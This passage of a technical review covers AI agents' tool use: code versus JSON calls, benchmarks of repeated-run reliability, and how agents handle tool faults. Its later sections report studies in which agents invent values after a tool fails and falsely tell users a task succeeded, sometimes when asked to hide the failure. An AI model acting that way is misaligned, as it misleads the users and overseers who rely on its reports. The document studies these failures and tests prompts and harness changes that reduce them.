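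Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models, but this count includes several weak models that solved almost nothing in any format. Llama-2-7B, for example, solved no tasks with code, one with JSON and two with text. Claude Instant did better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%). The limit of ten turns favoured code, because an agent making one JSON call per turn could run out of turns on a long task.

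To remove code's advantage in combining calls, Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that needed only one call. Most models still did about as well or better with code. Open models consistently did worst with JSON, but commercial models did fairly well with it, perhaps because their developers had trained them on it. Much of GPT-4's large gain on the 82 tasks probably came from combining calls.

A smaller study, *GeoJSON Agents* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It compared two agents built on GPT-4o to analyse map data. The one that wrote Python solved 68 of 70 tasks, and the one that called ready-made functions solved 60. An agent that calls functions is limited to those its developers have provided, so part of the gap may come from missing functions rather than difficulty with JSON.

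### The same comparison with newer models

By 2026 developers had trained many models extensively on JSON calls, so the early results might no longer hold. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with code on 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. In the code condition, the model wrote one Python script that called the functions.

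Eleven of the 14 models scored at least as high with code as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, rising from 72.2% to 82.8%, and GPT-5.6 Terra gained as much. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% in both formats. But the overall average was slightly lower with code, 77.0% against 78.6%, because three models scored much lower. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1% and GPT-5.4 mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. Without these three, the average would be 82.3% with code and 78.0% with JSON.

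All three made the same mistake. A script needs line breaks, for example:

```python
import json
from stubs import get_invoices
```

These models instead wrote a backslash and the letter n where the line break should be:

```text
import json\nfrom stubs import get_invoices
```

Python treats this as a single line, finds a misplaced backslash and rejects the whole script before running any of it. `\n` is the correct way to write a line break inside a JSON string. Since the harness received the script as an argument of a tool call, the models may have escaped the line breaks twice, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

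They argue that success with code depends on which generation a model belongs to. The release dates fit this poorly, because GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, wrote proper line breaks, while GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, did not. The fault also did not appear equally in every test. On tasks with chains of dependent calls, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% with JSON to 40.4% with code, but GPT-4o lost only about six points and GPT-5.4 mini gained about four.

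The mistake lowered the score more than it normally would because the harness ended each run after one script, so the model could not read the error message and try again. GPT-4o's fall of 27 points therefore measures how often its first script failed. In Luo and colleagues' system, which let the agents refine their work, GPT-4o did better with code than with function calls. A harness can also avoid the problem by accepting code outside a JSON string. *PyBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this by having models write ordinary Python between two special markers.

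Code also did worse on requests that needed several independent calls. In the benchmark's two main categories of this kind, accuracy averaged 85.5% with JSON and 71.4% with code. Patel and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the newline error, since a script with several calls usually has several lines, and they report that the gap narrows without the three affected models. In a separate test with 7 to 48 calls per request, however, code matched or beat JSON for 13 of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required JSON calls when there were up to 70, but at 100 it produced a complete set only with scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 JSON calls, so this is not a general limit of JSON.

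The format also affected token use and running time. Code used more tokens than JSON for requests with few calls, because its instructions were longer, but fewer for requests with more than about 26. On the chained tasks, code used 1.5 times as many input tokens. It took less time for 13 of the models, usually about half as long, but GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with code because it reasoned at greater length.

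### A test in which the tools did nothing

The functions in Patel and colleagues' experiment were stubs that just returned their arguments. One task was to find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and then the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. The circumference function returned only the radius. The model's script called it, calculated 2 × π × 7 separately and passed that number to the next function.

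This works because the model has learned the formula. If the first function had looked up a customer's balance, the model would have had nothing to pass on. The experiment measures whether models can write correct calls, but not whether they handle real results well. For example, the invoice program that missed customer C17's overdue invoice would have passed this kind of test, since all 40 of its calls were correct.

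The samples are also small. With 309 entries, each score has a margin of error of about four to five points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 1.3 points means little. The special tests had only 31 to 52 entries each, and the researchers treat the results for individual models there only as indications of direction. The main count is not decisive either. Leaving out the tie, code won for ten models and lost for three. If the formats were equally good and the models' results were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

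### Robots that drop things

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on simulated robots, where each movement changes what the agent has to deal with next. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the same functions for moving an arm, gripping and locating objects. One agent called the functions as separate tools and received camera images after every movement. The other wrote short Python programs that combined the functions, checked the results and requested images when it needed them.

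Across 700 task instances, success rose from 63.1% with tool calls to 71.7% with code. Only the code agent succeeded on 96 instances, and only the tool-call agent on 36, a much more uneven split than chance would normally produce. In one instance the robot had to put a moka pot on a stove, and both agents dropped it. The code agent worked out the pot's orientation from the shape of its lid, turned it upright and set it on the burner. Patel and colleagues' experiment could not have tested this kind of recovery, because it used stubs and nothing could go wrong after a correct call.

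On tasks where both agents succeeded, the code agent averaged 8.7 model calls per task and the JSON agent averaged 17.0. The estimated cost was $0.74 with the code agent and $1.63 with the JSON agent, but on one group of short tasks, the two cost about the same once failed runs were included.

Part of code's advantage comes from how the experiment limited the agents. Both had the same maximum number of model calls, 40 for most tasks, but the agent that wrote code could carry out many movements with a single call. In 52 of the 96 instances that only code solved, the agent with tool calls had reached the limit, and a higher one might have let it finish some of them. In some of the other 44, the difference was luck, because a learned movement policy that both agents could call worked in one run and not in the other.

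### Separating the tool from everything around it

Even with the same model, tasks and functions, a comparison like this tests two whole interfaces. The robot agent with code could use loops, store variables and control which images it received. Si and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the images by letting the tool-calling agent also request them only when needed. Its success rate on one benchmark fell from 83.0% to 68.5%, so fewer images alone could not explain why code did better. The experiment does not show how much each of the other features contributed.

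The prompt can considerably change the gap between code and tool calls. In one set of robot tasks without the learned movement policies, code led by 26 points, 68.8% to 42.8%, when both agents received a written guide to operating the robot. Without the guide, code fell to 66.4% and tool calls rose to 60.4%, which narrowed the gap to six points. Most of the original gap therefore came from the guide, which lowered the tool-calling agent's score. In Patel and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 mini's score with code rose from 45.2% to 80.6% when the prompt included many irrelevant functions, so its poor result in the main test may not reflect a fixed limit on its ability to write code.

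Larger differences are often harder to interpret because more has changed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 22.5% of tasks in RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, when it chose each position of the robot's hand directly from camera images. With Si and colleagues' code interface, it succeeded on 51.6%. But that agent also had a separate model for finding objects in images, a higher reasoning effort setting and different instructions. The result shows how much a complete system with tools can add to a current leading model, but not how much code adds on its own. The system never succeeded at pressing a button a given number of times, while the best specialised policy succeeded 96% of the time.

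Training a model to use tools can distort a comparison by making the model worse without them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on example solutions that used Python. The trained model scored 53.5% on BeyondAIME with Python and 34.1% without. This 19-point gap overstates the benefit of Python, because the model had scored 54.3% without any tool before the training. The training had taught it to depend on code, and when it had no interpreter it wrote programs anyway and made up their output. Adding text-only solutions to the training examples raised its score without Python to 49.0%.

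## Whether an agent succeeds again when the same task is repeated

The scores in comparisons like these are mostly averages, and agents with the same average can behave very differently. One agent that scores 75% might complete the same three-quarters of the tasks every time and always fail the rest, while another might complete each task three times out of four. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it handles and send the rest to its staff, but it could never be sure that the second would complete any given task. Researchers run each task several times to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

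### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a sensible measure if someone can pick out the good attempt, for example by running tests on several versions of a program. Picking one afterwards doesn't work for a customer service agent, because every attempt may issue a refund or change a booking. For this kind of work, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench*. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

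Suppose an agent has attempted a task n times and succeeded c times. Yao and colleagues estimate both measures by asking what would happen if someone drew k of those n runs at random:

```text
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

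For example, suppose an agent completed a task in 6 of 8 runs. The runs form 28 pairs. Both runs succeeded in 15 of these pairs, and both failed in one. Pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%.

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 96% | 54% |
| 4 | 100% | 21% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The zero in the last row only means that the agent failed at least one of the eight runs. An agent with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all eight about 10% of the time. Some researchers therefore raise the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.75^8, or about 10%. This second method distinguishes better between weak agents, but on average it overstates pass^k.

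### Customer service and office work

τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order. The shop's rules allow a return or an exchange but not both, so she wants whichever saves her more money, and she also wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent mentioned both amounts.

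GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. Newer models have since replaced it.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks at five fictional companies: a retailer, a travel company, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. A typical task is to change a hotel booking or give an employee access to an application. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task and reset the database before each attempt. An attempt fails if the final database lacks a required change, contains a wrong value or includes an extra change. A language model also checks the agent's final message in 30 tasks, but in the other 477 an agent can pass even if it tells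 the customer something false.

The table shows results for six of the models. The last three columns count the tasks that each model completed in all, some or none of its 20 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | pass^20 | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
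| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 15.53% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, and its attempts were independent, the probability of this on a given task would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, and it would probably not happen on any of the 507. Its successes are therefore concentrated in tasks that it solves reliably.

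If someone picks 20 different jobs at random from the benchmark, Opus 5 has a 66.5% chance of succeeding at each, so its chance of succeeding at all 20 is again about 0.03%, not 47.53%. A high pass^20 is useful to a company only if the company knows which tasks the agent handles dependably and gives the agent those tasks.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have single-attempt scores within one percentage point of each other, but their results differ much more when tasks are repeated. Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3. It also failed every attempt at 147 tasks, compared with only 31 for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice if someone could test each attempt before it took effect and discard the bad ones. In a live system, though, a failed attempt may already have caused harm, such as refunding the wrong order.

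The published pass^20 figures are not quite comparable. Li and colleagues say they used the second estimation method, which gives partial credit for tasks that the model completes only some of the time. A task completed 19 times out of 20 contributes 0.95^20, or 0.36. This explains why Kimi-K3 has a pass^20 of 17.60% when it completed only 13.4% of the tasks every time. But the figure for Opus 5 is exactly the share of tasks it completed every time, which suggests that they used the stricter method for that model. Comparing the share of tasks each model completed every time is safer, and it makes the gap between the two slightly wider.

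### Why the same task turns out differently

Much of the variation comes from the model. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. When two runs differ by even one token, they can make different tool calls and get different results, and from then on they may have little in common.

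Runs can differ even when the temperature is set to zero. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model outputs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a temperature of zero for every model that supported it, and outcomes still varied from run to run.

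The environment can also change between attempts, as when an agent searches the live web and finds a different page the second time. Thinkingbox avoids this by giving each attempt its own copy of the tools and data, but it still counts technical faults as failures. In a sample of 9,157 conversations from 15 sets of runs, 63 had such faults. If every run independently had that rate of faults, even a perfect agent would fail at least one of 20 attempts on about 13% of tasks.

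Simulated customers can also behave differently from one attempt to the next. In Thinkingbox the opening request is always the same, but a language model writes the later replies, so the agent may face a different conversation each time. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of these replies for claims unsupported by the task notes or the earlier conversation. The models flagged 6.3%, which is probably too high, because two people who reviewed 60 of the flagged replies each confirmed only about half. The share of flagged replies also ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, so the simulated customer may have been less reliable with some agents than with others.

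Real customers also phrase things differently, and Yao and colleagues wanted pass^k to cover this variation. But this means pass^k measures both how well an agent handles varied conversations and how consistently it behaves in the same one.

A language model acting as judge may mark the same behaviour differently on two occasions, which makes an agent look less consistent than it is. A mistake in an answer key can instead make a correct agent fail every time and appear consistently bad. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

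### A reliability score separate from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure an agent's reliability separately from how often it succeeds. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money across repeated runs |
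| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, the 26 airline tasks and GAIA, which has 165 questions that may require web browsing, reading files or running code. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the instructions the way a hurried user might type them, with abbreviations and typing errors. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

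They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had produced only small gains in reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Agents tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but rewording the instructions made some models considerably less accurate. Recent models estimated their overall success rate better than earlier ones did. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong, so a user could not rely on their confidence to decide which answers to check.

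### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The conclusion depends partly on how the researchers define consistency. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, their formula is:

```text
outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²
```

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, so an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, and the earlier example, with 6 successes in 8 runs, scores 0.25.

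On the Thinkingbox results, the formula ranks some agents that fail almost every task above good ones. MiniMax-M2.5 failed 504 of the 507 tasks on every attempt, which guarantees it a score of at least 0.99. Claude Opus 5's score is between 0.70 and 0.94, based on the published counts.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula so that consistency would measure something other than how often an agent succeeds, which accuracy already shows. They argue that an agent that reliably completes the same 60% of tasks is far easier to manage than one that completes every task 60% of the time. They acknowledge that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that point. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 support their view, since the two have similar accuracy but would need very different supervision.

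The formula works less well for measuring progress over time. If a new model succeeds half the time on a task that its predecessor always failed, accuracy rises but consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. A flat consistency trend may therefore hide improvement. The researchers also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Small models may also score well because there are more tasks they always fail. The researchers offer a similar explanation for some models' higher consistency on GAIA's hardest questions.

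The overall score also leaves out safety, where recent models improved markedly, and averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers treat safety as a separate requirement because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a high average. This is sensible for deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it removes one of the clearest improvements from the trend. Two of the three robustness metrics also had little room to rise because most models scored close to the maximum.

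The temperature settings may also have affected the trend. Six of the 15 models were reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. These models did not let users set the temperature, so the researchers left them at their defaults. If the defaults allowed more randomness, some newer models were tested under harder conditions than older ones. Even so, the reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others.

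Results on Thinkingbox, by contrast, show that repeatability can improve faster than accuracy, or even while accuracy falls. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the score on one attempt roughly doubled, while the number of tasks completed every time rose from 70 to 241. GPT-6 Astra completed 231 tasks every time, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4, even though it scored lower on one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, released between those two, completed only 82 every time, so the trend was not steady. These comparisons cover one benchmark, and the Princeton study did not include Opus 5 or Astra.

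### Longer tasks

If every step carries some risk of error, agents should be less likely to repeat a success on longer tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Beyond pass@1* with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

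The effect of task length depended on the type of work. Scores included partial credit for completed subtasks, such as finding the cause of a bug or passing the tests. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. This may be because the time a person needs is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. An agent can use a program to merge several large files in a few tool calls, but moving an old code base to a new version of Python may require many changes that depend on one another.

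Partial credit measures how much of a task an agent completes, but not whether it would do the same again. The researchers also compared how much success rates varied between tasks. For the strongest models, this variation was at least 2.37 times as large on long tasks as on short ones, while for the middle group it was at most 1.26 times as large. They interpret high variation as a sign of capability. This is plausible because a model that fails nearly every long task will have similar success rates across them, but for the same reason, low variation is not evidence of reliability. Three attempts also give little information about any single task, since an agent with an 80% success rate would complete all three about half the time.

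Khanal and colleagues found that the strongest models were the most likely to lose direction during a run, which they call a meltdown. They detected meltdowns in up to 19% of runs by looking for a sudden increase in the variety of tools used over five steps. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious plans, which then fail. But their measure would miss an agent stuck repeating the same call, because such an agent uses few different tools.

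### Whether a better harness helps

Khanal and colleagues compared a harness that ran an ordinary loop of reasoning and action with one that also gave the model a memory of earlier events. On long tasks, the memory lowered the partial-credit score or made no difference for each of the ten models. This is evidence against one simple kind of memory, but storing information outside the model can still help, as it did in Serval's counter experiment.

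A harness can also enforce some rules itself. For example, τ-bench's airline tools reject any payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But the free baggage policy is only in the written instructions, so the model has to calculate how many bags the customer must pay for and may get a different answer each time. Moving that calculation into the booking tool would remove one source of variation, but it would not help with decisions that depend on understanding what the customer wants, such as whether to return the water bottle or exchange the chair.

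## What agents do when a tool fails or returns bad data

Most of the experiments so far used tools that worked. In ordinary use, services go down, reply too late or return outdated records. The agent then has to notice the problem, decide what to do and tell the user what happened. It can fail at any of these steps even if its own calls were correct.

### Where a tool call can go wrong

Suppose a shop's agent has to refund $50 to a customer who received a damaged lamp. It can fail at eight points.

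| Point of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent cancels the order instead of refunding part of it. |
| Invented tool | It calls `refund_customer`, but the harness offers only `refund_payment`. |
| Malformed argument | It writes "fifty dollars" where the schema requires a number. |
| Valid argument for the wrong entity | It refunds another customer with the same surname. |
| Timeout | The payment service does not reply within the time limit. |
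| Stale or truncated result | The lookup returns yesterday's record, or only part of the order. |
| Misread result | It reads 5000 cents as $5,000. |
| False report of completion | It tells the customer that the money is on its way, but the refund failed. |

Checking a call against the tool definitions catches invented tools and malformed arguments, but it misses valid calls that do the wrong thing, such as refunding the wrong customer. Failure counts can group these two kinds of error together. For example, the human reviewers for *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, put wrong dates and entities in the same category as incomplete arguments.

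In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators read 170 failed runs step by step to find each run's critical failure, meaning the earliest mistake from which the agent never recovered, and assigned it to one of nine categories. The runs came from 11 settings, including τ-bench's shop tasks, fault diagnosis in cloud services and web research. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their average agreement was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of those 30 runs came from the last group of 45, which the team annotated after finalizing the categories.

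The most common critical failure was a misread tool result, in 52 of the 170 failed runs. In one run, an agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options, which did not match the data it had received. Failure to follow instructions or the agreed plan was second, with 41 runs. An unreachable tool or service was the critical failure in eight runs, and an invalid call in only one. This count may miss many invalid calls, because an error message gives the agent a chance to correct the call, and the sample excludes every run that succeeded.

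### Making tools fail on purpose

Researchers use fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail in a test, to measure how often an agent completes its task despite a given fault. Annotated failures do not show this rate. The researchers place a layer of software between the agent and its tools. This layer passes calls through until a chosen step, where it returns a timeout, an error or an altered value instead of the real result. The researchers can then compare the run with a run of the same task in which nothing failed.

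*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tests how agents respond to tool faults in 24 tasks set in simulated file systems, travel booking, share trading and similar settings. It uses Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, each in one version that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. In each of the 1,920 runs, either nothing failed or one of four faults occurred once. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected an argument as if a developer had renamed it, or returned a plausible wrong value. The wrong values, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing, came without an error message, which makes them silent failures.

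| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a normal run | Three or more calls in a row to the same tool | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

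Agents noticed each of the three faults that produced an error message about equally often. They noticed the wrong value in 58.8% of runs, but that figure overstates their ability to spot it, because they also reported a problem after 26.8% of successful calls.

Two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so figures near 60% are within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly made success less likely. The wrong value looks harmless on this measure because Kraishan changed what the agent read, not the underlying data, so an agent can give a customer the wrong balance and still leave the database correct.

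The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because there were only three pairs of models and only the Qwen3 pair showed a clear difference in noticing faults. None of the six models was among the leading models of late 2026.

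A language model judged whether the agent had noticed each fault. It saw the call, the result and the agent's next message, but wasn't told whether anything had gone wrong. If an agent noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it, the fault counted as missed. The judge agreed with Kraishan's own labels on 85.9% of 92 runs (kappa 0.69). Errors at this rate make small differences doubtful, but are unlikely to explain the 32-point gap unless they fell mostly on the runs with a wrong value.

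Most repeated calls were retries with different arguments. Agents made three or more identical calls in a row in less than 2% of runs with a fault. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) similarly found repeated calls in only 34 of 1,080 runs in which agents received assistance, but agents kept repeating calls after 84 of the 164 incidents.

Agents can also vary their retries and still fail to recover. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) examined failed runs with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of these runs, agents kept calling tools without recovering, and in another 26.7% they stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The researchers used medians to separate heavy from light tool use, so the 48.6% figure partly reflects that definition.

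### Answers based on unusable results

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied only the model's reply to the user after a failure. They wrote 1,024 requests for values that only an internal system could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call a tool, and every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying could not help. The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned.

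A judge model sorted the responses into four groups. In an honest report, the agent withholds the value and explains that the tool failed. In an unfaithful refusal, it withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as a lack of permission. In a hedged answer, it gives a value with a warning, and in a fabrication, it gives a value with no warning. The researchers call fabrications and unfaithful refusals dishonest, though the experiment did not test whether the agent meant to deceive.

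By this definition, 97 of 688 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and 96 of those were fabrications. The researchers had excluded 336 of the original 1,024 requests that asked for something the tool did not offer, because a refusal on those grounds would have been true.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
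| Outdated value | ok | 18.6% |
| Missing field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model never made up a value when the tool returned an error status. The definition of fabrication includes replies such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", which repeats the corrupted text as if it were the answer. A customer would probably notice a problem with that reply, but not with an invented balance of $4,182.30. The published rates count both kinds of reply together, so they do not show how often the model invented a believable number.

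The grading also had little human checking. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the model it graded, and one person checked a sample of 30 responses. The reported 94.4% agreement on the requests that counted means 17 of 18 responses. The judge found all ten fabrications in the sample. On the excluded requests, however, the person rejected all ten of the judge's "unfaithful refusal" labels, so the researchers dropped those requests.

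The problem also appears with other models and prompts. Three other models, all smaller or openly available, also fabricated more when prompted to rely on the tool's value. In a slightly different test, the dishonest rate was 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none included instructions for when a tool fails.

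### False reports after a visible failure

Agents sometimes report success even when they can see that something has failed. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks with a visible failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success, and 28.3% contained details the model could not have known.

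The users' requests in these tests differed from those behind the zero rate in the previous table, which may explain the apparent conflict. In a fifth of the tasks, the user pressed the model to choose between given answers, and in another fifth the user asked it to conceal the failure. In the three models tested first, the false-success rate reached 85.0% on the forced choices and was also high when the user asked for concealment. It was close to zero when the user made a neutral request, made an urgent one or simply expected an answer. Each task appeared with only one kind of request, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this pattern.

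Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, falsely claimed success in 34.0% and 25.0% of their responses, compared with 6.0% for the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B. People graded all 3,600 responses in the study, which avoids the problem of one model judging another. But Zhu and colleagues do not report having a second person grade any of them, so the reliability of the labels is unknown.

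### Giving the model a way to report failure

Sethi and colleagues greatly reduced fabrication by requiring the model to begin its answer with `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` and listing in the prompt the kinds of result that counted as failures. This addition to the prompt cut dishonest responses from 97 to 6 out of 688. When the prompt told the model to check the result but didn't name a failure state, 31 or 45 dishonest responses remained, depending on the wording. The addition also helped with the standard prompts of three frameworks, though less. CrewAI's rate of dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on requests held back for this test.

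Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, but this did not help. They noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. These errors were harder to spot than garbled output such as "#Zx!!", because a bank balance that is 30% too high still looks like a normal balance.

When Zhu and colleagues required the model to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action), false claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%. A plain instruction to be open about failures reduced them only to 9.3%. The four fields came with other new wording, so the experiment does not show which part made the difference. Graders could also often recognise the four-field responses by their format.

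Both benchmarks contain only failures, so they don't measure how often these instructions would make a model reject a good result. A model that always wrote "FAILED" would do very well. The harness could also check results before the model sees them and turn silent failures into explicit errors. Sethi and colleagues expect this to work but have not tested it. The check would catch a balance that isn't a number, but not an incorrect number.

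### Checking before execution and limiting retries

Some faults can be caught before a tool runs. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) had a model write a checklist from the task and the tool documentation, grade its own program against it and revise the program before running anything. In one travel task, the model was searching for a hotel with a gym but no pool and passed "-pool" to the search tool as a preference. The tool did not support this, but the program would have run without an error. The checklist exposed the mistake, and the revised program filtered out the hotels with pools after the search.

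On a benchmark of tasks that combine several tools, checking the program against a checklist before running it raised average success across seven models from 62% to 86%. Running the program first and revising it after seeing the output or error reached only 74%, because many of the faults raised no error. Checking beforehand did not help on tasks that mostly needed a single call, and it made results worse when the documentation gave the wrong names for arguments, because the checklist then required those names. It also cannot prevent timeouts or bad results, which arise only once the tool runs.

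When a tool fails during a run, a harness can retry, but it should limit the number of attempts and match its response to the fault. Waiting and trying again may fix a timeout but will not repair a malformed argument or update old data. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that chooses a response for each type of failure. With one recovery attempt allowed, it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for plain retries and 88.2% for starting again with a new plan. Most of this evidence comes from a simulation without a live model, in which the researchers chose both the faults and the categories the harness could recognise.

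### A refund that times out

Retrying a lookup is usually harmless, but retrying a refund may pay the customer twice. Suppose an agent requests a $50 refund on a $200 order. The payment service sends the money, but its reply gets lost, and the harness returns a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived or if the service were still processing it.

If the agent gives up, it may tell the customer that the refund failed when the money has already gone out. If it tries again, the total depends on what happened to the original request:

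| What happened to the original request | Retry at once | Check for a refund, then retry if there is none | Retry with the same request identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| The service paid, but the reply was lost | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| The service pays after the agent has checked | $100 | $100 | $50 |

A request identifier, which engineers call an idempotency key, is a label that the agent or the harness attaches to the call:

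```json
{"name": "refund_payment",
 "input": {"order_id": "8841", "amount_cents": 5000,
           "idempotency_key": "order-8841-damaged-lamp"}}
```

The service stores the key with the outcome and, if another request arrives with the same key, returns that outcome instead of paying again. The original request has to include the key, because the service can't match a key that appears only on the retry. A full refund often needs less protection, since many services reject a second full refund of the same payment. But two partial refunds of $50 on a $200 order can both be valid, so the service may accept an accidental repeat.

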